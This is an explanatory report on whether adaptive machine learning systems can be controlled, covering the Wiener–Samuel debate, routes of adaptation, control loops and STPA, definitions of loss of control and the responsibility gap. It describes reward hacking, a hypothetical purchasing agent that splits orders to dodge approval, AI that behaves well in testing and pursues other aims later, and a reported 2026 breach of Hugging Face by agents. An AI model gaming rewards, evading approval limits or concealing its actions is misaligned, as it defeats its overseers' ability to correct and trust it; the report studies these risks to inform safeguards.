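# Whether machine learning systems can be controlled once they adapt beyond what their users intended

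## How a learning system comes to act beyond what its user intended

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes partly from data or experience and partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, recommendation feeds and chat assistants depend on it, as do software agents, which connect a model to tools so that it can take a series of actions as well as answer questions. Because nobody writes out in advance everything such a system will do, people have feared from the field's early years that it will start to act in ways its users never wanted, and that by then nobody will be able to stop it. After Microsoft launched and quickly unplugged its chatbot Tay in March 2016, Dhar expressed a typical version of this fear in *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?*, writing that adaptive learning machines are very difficult to control in complex environments.

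This fear combines two claims, that learning leads a system to act beyond what people intended and that people then cannot control it. Controlling a system means being able to set limits on it, see what it does, correct it, and stop it before it does serious harm. Either problem can occur without the other, since a system that surprises its users may still be easy to switch off, while one that does exactly what its operator asked may act too fast for anyone to stop it.

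### Training, weights and reward

A program that plays draughts (checkers in the United States) cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. Suppose the score is its lead in pieces plus its lead in available moves, each multiplied by a weight. With both weights at 1, a capture that wins one piece but leaves the program three available moves behind scores 1 − 3 = −2. A quiet move that keeps the pieces level and gains one available move scores 1, so the program plays the quiet move. Over the next few hundred games, a training procedure shifts the weights towards values that went with winning. If the weight on pieces rises to 4 and the weight on available moves falls to 0.5, the same capture scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the quiet move scores 0.5, so the program now captures.

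Nobody wrote a rule in favour of captures. The only change is in two numbers. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs, and training is the process that adjusts them. The reward, or score, is the quantity that training is designed to increase. In this example, it is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, training makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. Developers of chat assistants also base scores on people's ratings of answers, or on how many tests the model's code passes when it is run.

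The example is a much simplified version of a real program that Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, began writing in 1949 for the IBM 701 computer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes it as among the world's first successful self-learning programs. The program adjusted the weights it used to evaluate a position based on the results of its search of later positions. It had a short list of weights, each for a factor that Samuel had named. A large language model, the kind behind today's chat assistants, has billions of weights without such labels, and an engineer who reads them learns little about how the model will behave.

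Developers usually freeze a model's weights when training ends, so the weights do not change while people use it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes large language models as fundamentally static in this sense. In continual learning, a system keeps updating from new experience after it has been put into use. The persistent difficulty is balancing stability (keeping old abilities) with plasticity (gaining new ones), because training on new material can damage existing abilities.

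Adaptation requires a lasting change in behaviour. A frozen model can answer the same question differently on two days because the surrounding conversation has changed, but that alone is not adaptation. Gao and colleagues use a similar definition, requiring that an update persist and alter how the agent acts later, which rules out a passing response to an instruction.

### Four routes of adaptation

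Every machine learning product has been trained before release. The developer chooses the data and the score the system is trained to improve, runs the training, tests the result and decides whether to ship it. This gives the developer time to look for unwanted behaviour and retrain the system before anyone uses it.

Retraining on data from users changes a system's weights after release. An operator can retrain in batches, collecting clicks or conversations for some weeks, then training a new version and testing it before it replaces the old one. Or the operator can update the weights after each interaction, with no pause for testing. Retraining in batches can leave the operator with much more control, even when both methods use the same algorithm.

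A system's stored memory and instructions can change between sessions while its model's weights stay the same. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the software and settings around a model: its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and the loop that determines when it stops. An agent that records a lesson from a failed task and loads it the next week has adapted, even though its model is frozen. Under the paper's definition, learning a reusable procedure can count as adaptation, but merely adding to a log under fixed rules does not.

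Some systems go further and rewrite their own code or tools. They may change a single tool, or the logic that governs memory, recovery from failure and stopping. They can also revise the part of themselves that proposes revisions. In one case that Wei and colleagues report, a plugin let the coding agent Codex write tools during a simulated office task and keep them for later ones. On the first spreadsheet task, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the work took 54.9% longer and used 15.7% more text. Savings appeared from the second task onwards. However, two sets of figures for the first task disagree, and nobody has yet repeated the trial under matched conditions.

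A system's performance can change greatly while its underlying model stays frozen. In results that Wei and colleagues cite, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.89% on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks with its initial set-up, and 77.58% after an optimisation procedure revised its harness and written instructions. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, scored 76.20% after a different optimiser revised only its written instructions. The two approaches were not compared at equal cost, so the results do not show which is better. Because the system around a model can change this much, knowing that the model is frozen gives a user little indication of whether the product will behave next month as it does today.

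| Route | What changes | Who can inspect the change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Weights | The developer, mainly by testing behaviour | Return to a saved earlier version of the weights |
| Retraining on data from users | Weights, after release | The operator; users notice only different behaviour | Return to an earlier version, if the operator kept one |
| Stored memory and instructions | Text and settings that later sessions load | The operator, and users where the product displays them | Delete or restore the entry |
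| Rewriting code or tools | Programs that the agent runs | Anyone with access to the code and the skill to read it | Restore the earlier code |

Changes to memory, instructions and code are generally easier to inspect than changes to weights. A person can open a text file, compare it with an earlier version and trace who or what altered it. Wei and colleagues note that engineers may have to run controlled experiments to explain why two versions of a model behave differently. But even when its code is readable, a revised tool can pass every check on its own and still cause failures elsewhere, because other parts of the system depend on its output.

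Rollback, the replacement of a changed system with an earlier version, also has limits that differ by route. A developer that has published its weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Removing the influence of one group of users while keeping the rest of what the system learned is harder than restoring an old version, because training spreads the effect of each example over many weights. No form of rollback can undo effects outside the software, such as a deleted customer record or a payment that has left the account.

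Agents in today's products probably adapt mainly through stored memory and revised instructions. Self-written tools seem to be at an early stage, and language models whose weights change during use seem to be the exception. These conclusions are inferred from two surveys of methods, neither of which covers products. Gao and colleagues called fully autonomous self-evolution an aspiration rather than the current norm. Wei and colleagues, writing in 2026, give practical reasons for developers to change the harness. A company that rents a model through a programming interface can't access the weights, but it can revise instructions, memory and tools at will, and it saves the cost of retraining.

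People can also stay involved in the process. Wei and colleagues' definition of harness self-evolution allows human approval before a revision takes effect. It also keeps the final assessment, meaning the scoring and its records, outside what the system may revise. An agent may rewrite its internal checks but not the test that decides whether the rewrite was an improvement. This is a rule for designers, and a badly built system could break it.

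### User intent, developer intent and the written objective

Whether a system has gone beyond what people intended depends on whose intent is meant. User intent is what the person using a system wants it to do and not do, including limits that the person never thought to state. For example, someone who asks an agent to free up disk space does not want it to delete the family photographs. Developer intent is what the company that built the system wants from it. The written objective is the score or instruction that the system works towards, and it is always shorter and cruder than either intention.

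*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives an example of the gap between what a user intends and the objective a machine is given. A factory owner has his bottle plant programmed for maximum productivity, and he is bankrupted by unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The plant met its objective, but the owner wanted bottles that people would buy, and the program did not account for demand. The example does not depend on learning, since a fixed program with the same objective would also have bankrupted him.

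Users and developers can also want different things. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on the history of these ideas, remarks that the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water, takes the viewpoint of a designer rather than a user. A user's problem may be that the designers never had her needs in mind. For example, a shopping assistant that a retailer has trained to steer customers towards expensive goods acts against the customers' wishes while remaining fully under the retailer's control.

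### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* mentions a well-known engineering story about robots that learned to collect the reward for finished work by disabling their own sensors. For example, a designer might want a robot to clean a floor. A computer cannot measure cleanliness directly, so the designer rewards the robot when its camera registers no dirt. Early in training, the robot tries actions more or less at random. Some slowly remove dirt, while others leave the camera covered or facing a wall, which earns the reward at once. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions preceded the reward, so after enough trials the robot covers its camera and leaves the floor as it was.

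The same essay mentions simulated creatures that "learned to walk" by exploiting faults in the simulation's physics. It retells these as familiar anecdotes, without details of the experiments, so they illustrate a mechanism but cannot show how often it occurs. The mechanism requires only a score that differs from the intent in some case and a search thorough enough to find that case, so it can occur without malice or understanding on the robot's part. Mathematicians have since proved theorems about when a score can avoid this problem.

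Wiener had described the danger in 1960 for a much graver case, a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers would have to train it on a war game. If the game's rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may settle on a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

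Reward hacking differs from both plain error and misuse. A robot that mistakes a dark rug for dirt loses time and reward, so more training will tend to correct the error. In reward hacking, the score goes up as the behaviour gets worse, so more training on the same score entrenches the behaviour, and the developer has to detect the problem by some means other than the score. In misuse, the machine does what its user wants, as when an owner sends the robot next door to film the neighbours. A better objective for cleaning floors would not help there, because the fault is in the user.

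### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener's article in *Science* on 6 May 1960 was the first full statement of the dispute over whether people can control learning machines. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued against the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore intervene at any time.

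Wiener's argument was mainly about time. He granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is no longer useful. Learning makes the delay worse because the designer and operator lose an effective grasp of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working switch but lack the information he needs to decide when to use it.

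He concluded from this that if people use a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Later retellings tend to simplify this conditional claim. On his account, disaster requires both a wrong objective and no way to intervene in time, so fixing either would prevent it.

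Samuel replied in the same journal on 16 September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints extracts from his reply, in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, nothing comes out that someone has not put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in that last sentence, which the extracts omit.

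Arthur Samuel and Wiener were both writing about Samuel's checkers-playing computer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. Wiener gave the time as 10 to 20 hours and concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

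What Samuel put into the program supports part of each position. He supplied the rules of the game, a sense of direction (roughly, what counts as progress towards a win) and a list of factors that might matter. He left out the weights and even their signs, so the program had to find out whether more of a given factor was good or bad. As he maintained in his reply to Wiener, everything the program did came from his instructions and the games it played, and its only goal was the one he had set. Yet he could not have written down the finished weights beforehand or predicted the moves that followed from them, and a player who could have done so would not have lost. "Put in" can mean that a person caused a behaviour or that a person foresaw it. Samuel had caused the program's behaviour, as he claimed, but Wiener was right that he could not foresee it.

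Wiener overreached when he treated defeat at draughts as an escape from control, because a program may exceed its author in one narrow skill and leave all of the author's means of control intact. Samuel's program could only choose legal moves on a board. He could read its list of factors, stop the computer and change the weights. He also had an earlier version available, since the program trained by playing a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. The program's superiority was also modest. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* records that rote learning, in which the program simply stored some 53,000 positions for later use, produced a "better-than-average novice" that was weak in the middle of the game. Samuel conceded in the follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much improved version still could not outplay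 the masters.

Samuel's point about will does not address most of Wiener's case, because the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt even though the factory has no will. It does answer one passage, in which Wiener likened intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It also answers the popular version of the fear. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, cites the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer develops an independent intelligence and enslaves humanity.

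Neither man persuaded the other. After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later writing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. In a draft of those comments, Samuel complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". That complaint fits one of Wiener's examples fairly well. The bottle plant was never beyond control, because the owner could have stopped it on any day of those six months, and a weekly count of the warehouse would have shown him that he should. The complaint does not fit the machine that launches missiles, because its action is complete before anyone can check the results.

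## How to tell a lack of control from a failure to implement controls

People use "loss of control" both for cases like Wiener's bottle plant, which its owner could have stopped in time, and for cases like his missile-launching machine, which nobody could have stopped in time. The plant needed only a routine check. The missile machine needs a safeguard that works before launch, and if nobody knows of one, the only choice left is whether to build it.

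A lack of control means that no control known and usable at the time would have kept the system within its limits. If such a control was available but people didn't build it, switched it off, set it up wrongly or ignored its warning, the problem was a failure to implement controls.

### The control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop. The controller, which may be a person or a device, needs a limit that the system must stay within, a way to observe the system, a model of how it behaves, and a means to act on it. The controller observes the system's state, uses the model to predict what an action would do, acts, and observes again to check whether the action worked. It must complete this loop in time to prevent damage.

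A living-room thermostat has all of this: a set temperature, a thermometer, a built-in assumption that closing the switch warms the room, a switch, and a room that cools slowly. If an installer wires the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, every component still works, but the assumption is false and the thermostat makes a cold room colder.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI risk named after a book by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies the same scheme to AI. A company that runs an AI agent observes it mainly through logs. If the logs were forged, the company could not tell what the agent was doing, and it would have no logs from a copy of the agent running on someone else's computer.

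When a system learns, the supervisor's model of it tends to fail first. The logs still arrive and the off switch still works, but she interprets the logs using expectations she formed before the system changed, which puts her in the position of Wiener's ataxic patient.

The need for time can be written as a condition:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to serious harm

Both sides measure time from the moment the system first goes past what its users want. An alarm that sounds within a second is no help if the only person allowed to shut the system down is asleep for the next seven hours. An automatic block reduces all three times on the left almost to zero, but somebody has to choose its limit in advance, and the block will apply that limit even when an exception would be sensible.

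### A purchasing agent that splits its orders

In a hypothetical example, a company lets a software agent buy its supplies, but a manager must approve any order above $1,000. The agent scores higher when supplies arrive faster, loses nothing for surplus stock, and keeps a stored memory of lessons from earlier orders. Approval usually takes a day, while smaller orders go through at once. The agent records this difference and starts to split large purchases. Before long it places a $900 order every ten minutes, which adds up to 144 orders and $129,600 a day, without any single order breaking the approval rule.

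Suppose the company can absorb a mistake of $10,000, and anything above this counts as serious harm. The agent places its twelfth order 110 minutes after the first, bringing the total to $10,800, so detection, decision and action together must take less than 110 minutes. A manager who reviews purchases once a week may take seven days just to detect the problem, and by then the agent can have spent $907,200.

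With a daily cap of $5,000, by contrast, the payment system refuses the sixth order, 50 minutes after the start, because it would raise the total from $4,500 to $5,400. The cap works even if nobody notices that the agent has learned anything or understands what it has learned.

Even with the cap, a person still needs to check the spending. The cap resets at midnight, so the agent could place five orders just before midnight and five just after, spending $9,000 in 90 minutes. Over seven unattended days it could spend $31,500. But the cap lengthens the time to serious harm from 110 minutes to at least a day, which is enough for someone who checks every morning to notice the problem in time. The agent learned its behaviour and nobody at the company foresaw it, but the company could still have controlled it with an ordinary setting in its payment system.

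### Tracing accidents to faults in the loop

Analysts using older methods of hazard analysis look for the component that broke. These methods suit machines with fixed behaviour, but they would reveal no fault at the purchasing company, where the agent, the approval rule and the payment system all did what their designers specified. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the controls around a system fail to keep it within its safety limits.

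The matching method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as unlimited spending. She then draws the control structure, showing who can give which commands and what information comes back. Next, she asks how each command could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. Freezing the purchasing agent's account after a weekly review, for example, comes too late. Unfreezing the account before anyone has deleted the lesson from the agent's memory ends the freeze too soon. Finally, she works out why each unsafe command might occur.

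Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied this approach to AI. They examined the simplest arrangement, in which people supervise a working system that contains an AI, and asked how each part of the control loop could fail. Their main text describes 16 scenarios. Five concern the supervisors' rules: the limits may be missing, badly chosen, abandoned too early, or applied too slowly, or the supervisors may refuse to shut down a system they have come to depend on. Six concern the supervisors' beliefs about the AI, for example about its abilities or goals. In four, the AI does not carry out a command, and in one it exploits the mechanism that checks who is giving commands.

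On this count, 11 of the 16 scenarios depend on what people decide or believe. The figure doesn't measure how often such faults occur, because Barrett and colleagues derived the scenarios by reasoning, not by counting accidents. Human and machine causes can also overlap. One of the false beliefs arises because a model behaves well during testing and pursues other aims afterwards, so the supervisor's error originates in the AI. The analysis treats learning as a separate cause, because a system that learns in use or receives an update can make its supervisor's understanding of it out of date.

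They then tried their framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. Supervisors sample both flagged and unflagged messages to check that the agent is working properly. In one scenario, the supervisors add a keyword to the agent's instructions, which makes it flag far too many messages or upsets its judgement more widely. The researchers found their own framework easy to apply, but they did not compare it with any other method. They also left out groups of agents and systems that alter their own training or design, the latter being the systems that worry people most. It remains open whether the approach extends to machines much more capable than people. They suggest that if it showed that no control structure could work, designers would at least learn this before building the system.

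Barrett and colleagues also repeat Leveson's warning that control loops decay. After some years without accidents, an organisation may conclude that its safeguards were unnecessary and relax them. When an accident follows, investigators are tempted to fix only its immediate trigger and not the habits that let the safeguards lapse.

### Five kinds of case

STPA is used to explain how control failed, but it does not cover whether anyone could have done better at the time. The classification below, which is original to this report and not established in the safety literature, addresses that question.

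| Case | In the purchasing example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody built the control | The payment system has no daily cap | Failure to implement |
| Someone switched it off or misconfigured it | A clerk lifts the cap for a busy season and forgets to restore it | Failure to implement |
| It gave a warning and nobody acted | The bank reports 144 payments in a day, and the email goes unread | Failure to implement |
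| It ran as designed and the system got round it | The agent discovers that another department's account has a cap of its own | Disputed |
| No known control would have worked | None, since a single cap across all accounts would have held | Lack of control |

An accident usually involves several controls, so the test applies to each one separately. If any known and usable control would have kept the system within limits, the accident as a whole counts as a failure to implement controls. To establish a lack of control, an investigator has to show that every known control would have failed, alone or in combination. That is much harder to prove, and early accounts seldom contain enough detail. For example, Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a United Nations brief that found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential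 handling, monitoring and response when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026.

An accident counts as a failure to implement controls only if it could have been prevented by a control that left the system able to do its job. Not using the system is excluded because it is always possible, and if it counted as a control, no accident could show a lack of control. People who deploy a system knowing that no suitable control exists make a serious mistake, but their mistake is the decision to deploy rather than a failure to implement controls.

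When a system gets round a working control, people can reasonably disagree about which description fits. The purchasing agent found a gap between two accounts that any auditor would have closed, so the cap looks poorly designed. But if the company closed that gap and the agent kept finding others after every repair anyone could think of, at some point the fault would no longer lie in a particular control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) takes both views of the Hugging Face breach. The immediate lesson, in the panel's judgement, is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions, so it is unclear whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan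 around them. The panel's page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

Many of these cases can be settled by asking what other safeguards the operator could have used. If another known safeguard would have caught the system after it got past the first, the accident was a failure to implement controls. If the operator had combined the best known safeguards and the system defeated them all, there was no known way to control it.

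### Hindsight and cost

Hindsight bias can make a lack of control look like a failure to implement controls, because the missing control seems obvious after an accident. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told how the war ended judged that outcome more likely, given the facts available beforehand, than people who were not told. Likewise, an investigator who knows that the agent split its orders will find it hard to imagine not having thought of a cap.

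The best protection is evidence from before the accident that the control was known. This can be a published standard, an earlier incident, the company's own security policy or a setting in the product's manual. The purchasing case passes this test easily, because employees were splitting orders to avoid approval long before software agents could, and company payment cards commonly have daily limits. A control that an engineer first proposes in the accident report fails the test, however simple it looks.

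Missed warnings also need careful interpretation. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would need more than 33 hours to read each day's 1,000 false alerts at two minutes each. If they missed a genuine alert among them, it would be unfair to say that they ignored a warning. The fault lies in the design of the monitor, or in the decision to assign so few people to read its alerts.

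A control can also be available but too expensive to reasonably demand. An article on Robohub, a robotics website, compares a human supervisor who corrects silly recommendations on a television website, which creates little value, with one in a nuclear power station, where the situation is completely different. At the purchasing company, a manager could approve every order. At the normal rate of 12 orders a day and two minutes each, this would take about 100 hours a year and cost $5,000 at $50 an hour. That expense is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the possible $907,200 loss exceeds about 0.55%. But the cap removes most of that loss for almost nothing, so with the cap in place the company can reasonably decline to check every order.

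A control therefore counts as usable if its burden was proportionate to the harm that people could expect when they decided whether to use it, including harm to outsiders, which operators tend to leave out. The time of the decision matters because an operator's own choices can make a control harder to use later. Barrett and colleagues describe supervisors who recognise that they should take a system offline but will not, because revenue, essential services or their own reputations have come to depend on it. Similarly, a hospital that could easily have switched off a faulty booking agent at the outset gives up that control if it dismisses its booking staff and comes to depend on the agent.

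### Supervisors who stop looking

Decades of research on automation show that people are bad at supervising machines, even though human supervision looks like an inexpensive and adaptable control. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. And if a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the supervisor cannot check those decisions as they are made.

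When a system keeps working without faults, its supervisor begins to assume that it always will and stops looking for errors. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found this complacency in both experts and novices. Training does little to prevent it, and it is strongest when supervisors have other tasks competing for their attention. People stay more alert when they watch an unreliable system, so the danger is greatest with systems that rarely fail.

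A whole institution can also become complacent. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reported in 2018 that a risk-assessment system in Washington, D.C. had been in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had long assumed that somebody had tested it rigorously.

These findings affect how an investigator should classify a case. A manager who has to approve 144 similar orders a day will spend nearly five hours on them, and after a week or two he will probably approve them without checking. It is more accurate to record that the company misconfigured the control than that the manager had every opportunity to object and failed to act. The control depended on attention that people cannot sustain, a limit designers have known about since the 1980s. An approval step works better when the manager reviews only the few orders that an automatic check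 has flagged as unusual.

### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is also a policy term, and its definitions have different requirements. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition in the AI literature and none they could borrow from other industries. In the car industry, for instance, the term can refer to a vehicle veering from the driver's intended path. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

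This exercise produced three grades. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and stays below the economic threshold the US government uses to identify national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues regard the boundaries as approximate. One of their aims was to prevent false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control.

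*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as occurring only when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The UN panel's definition of September 2026 covers any situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", regardless of the consequences.

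The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is one of a series of expert assessments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the works that describe AI systems operating outside human control. The 2025 edition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, also required "no clear path to regaining control", a much stricter condition than the UN panel's.

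| Definition | What it requires | Does the purchasing agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Three grades by severity and persistence | Only as a Deviation |
| Somani and colleagues | Failed oversight and potentially catastrophic consequences | No, the loss is too small |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Operation outside anyone's control, with no clear way back | No, the company can block payments |
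| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | No, they could have stopped it at any time |

These definitions also differ in whether they describe an event or an ability. The RAND definition describes an event, a failure of oversight, and applies equally whether no safeguard existed or someone had switched it off. The UN panel's wording describes what people are able to do, which is closer to a lack of control, but it doesn't specify whether an ability still counts if people have neglected to maintain it. A US bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal focuses most on the event. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the bill includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which seems to include the purchasing agent. Calling an incident a loss of control may therefore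 leave it unclear whether anyone could have prevented it.

Chin and colleagues object that most of this literature discusses loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as the freedom to set and revise goals. It also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts of the organisation whose goals do not conflict. They describe control as having levels, and losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. With the daily cap in place, the purchasing company loses control of its stationery budget for a day but keeps control of its finances. The definition is so broad that people have always lost control in this sense. It is useful for finding the level at which something went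 wrong, but less useful for deciding when to declare an emergency.

Disputes over definitions use up the time available for making decisions during an incident. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed a scale of warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that in exercises it ran in April and June 2025, built around an emergency at an AI laboratory, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. These exercises test people and procedures, so the results suggest that monitoring and response were too slow as they stood, but do not show that they could not be made faster.

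### The responsibility gap

If nobody could have controlled a machine, it seems unfair to blame anyone for what it did. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines regularly put us in this position. He held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user by specifying what the product will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so no manual can specify its behaviour, and neither maker nor user can predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control to be held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which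 he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

One of his examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument that the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology's behaviour, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible.

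The argument holds only if control requires prediction, and the lift is a counterexample. Its manufacturer could have added a rule that any call unanswered for five minutes overrides the learned schedule. Like the spending cap, this rule works whatever the lift has learned. Matthias also pointed out that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, but those errors need not be unlimited in size.

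Another of his examples supports his argument better. A vehicle on Mars learns from camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and it falls into a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to travel each way, so a technician's command to stop would arrive at least 40 minutes after the camera recorded the hole. No control from Earth can meet the timing condition unless the vehicle is more than 40 minutes from the edge. The designers could instead fit sensors that stop the vehicle at a steep drop. If the hole looked like firm ground to every sensor the vehicle could carry, no known control would have helped, and his conclusion about the loss would hold.

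Philosophers have challenged him on different points. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argued that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the arrangements people make while developing and adopting a learning machine, not on the technology itself, and that people can refuse machines for which nobody will answer. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argued that responsibility takes several forms, including being answerable for a decision and being accountable for its results, and that our practices are flexible enough to cover harm done by machines. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, questioned why a gap would be so bad if it existed and found the usual reasons weak.

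Johnson's reply is the most relevant to control. A manufacturer who cannot predict what a lift will do can still decide whether to sell it, and with what limits and warnings. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it seems to be the main one in most of the accidents he imagines. Königs's question is about ethics and does not change the engineering problem, since people would want the lift to stop at the 34th floor even if nobody were to blame when it did not.

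In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that connect control with responsibility. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or runs the system must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, which is an advantage because supervisors' attention tends to decline after half an hour at a screen.

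The purchasing agent fails the tracking condition once it starts splitting orders, because the company made the approval rule so that someone would consider large expenses, and the agent responds only to the $1,000 figure. The company may fail the tracing condition too. If the manager who signed for the agent believed that its behaviour was fixed, and the supplier's engineer who knew that it learned had never heard of the approval rule, then no one person understood enough to foresee the problem. A daily cap would still have limited the loss, but neither of them would have learned from it that the agent had changed.

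## What mathematical results prove about controlling learning systems

A daily cap limits an agent's spending whatever the agent has learned, but the company still doesn't know what the agent will do next. Ideally, the company would test beforehand whether a program will do harm, and run only the programs that pass. Mathematicians have proved that no such test can work for every program, and people sometimes take this to mean that nobody can control advanced AI. Other theorems concern imperfect scores, models that retrain on data they have influenced, and machines that could disable their own off switch. All these results depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

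### Why no general test for harm exists

In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

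Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result from whether a program stops to what it computes. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, nobody can write a general test of whether a program accepts only one password, or whether two programs always give the same results. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code's text, such as whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines, which is easy to test.

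*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. The proof takes an arbitrary program T and builds a longer program that first runs T in isolation, where T can hurt nobody, and then performs an action that harms people. The longer program therefore causes harm exactly when T stops. A general test for harm would also reveal whether T stops, which no procedure can do for every T.

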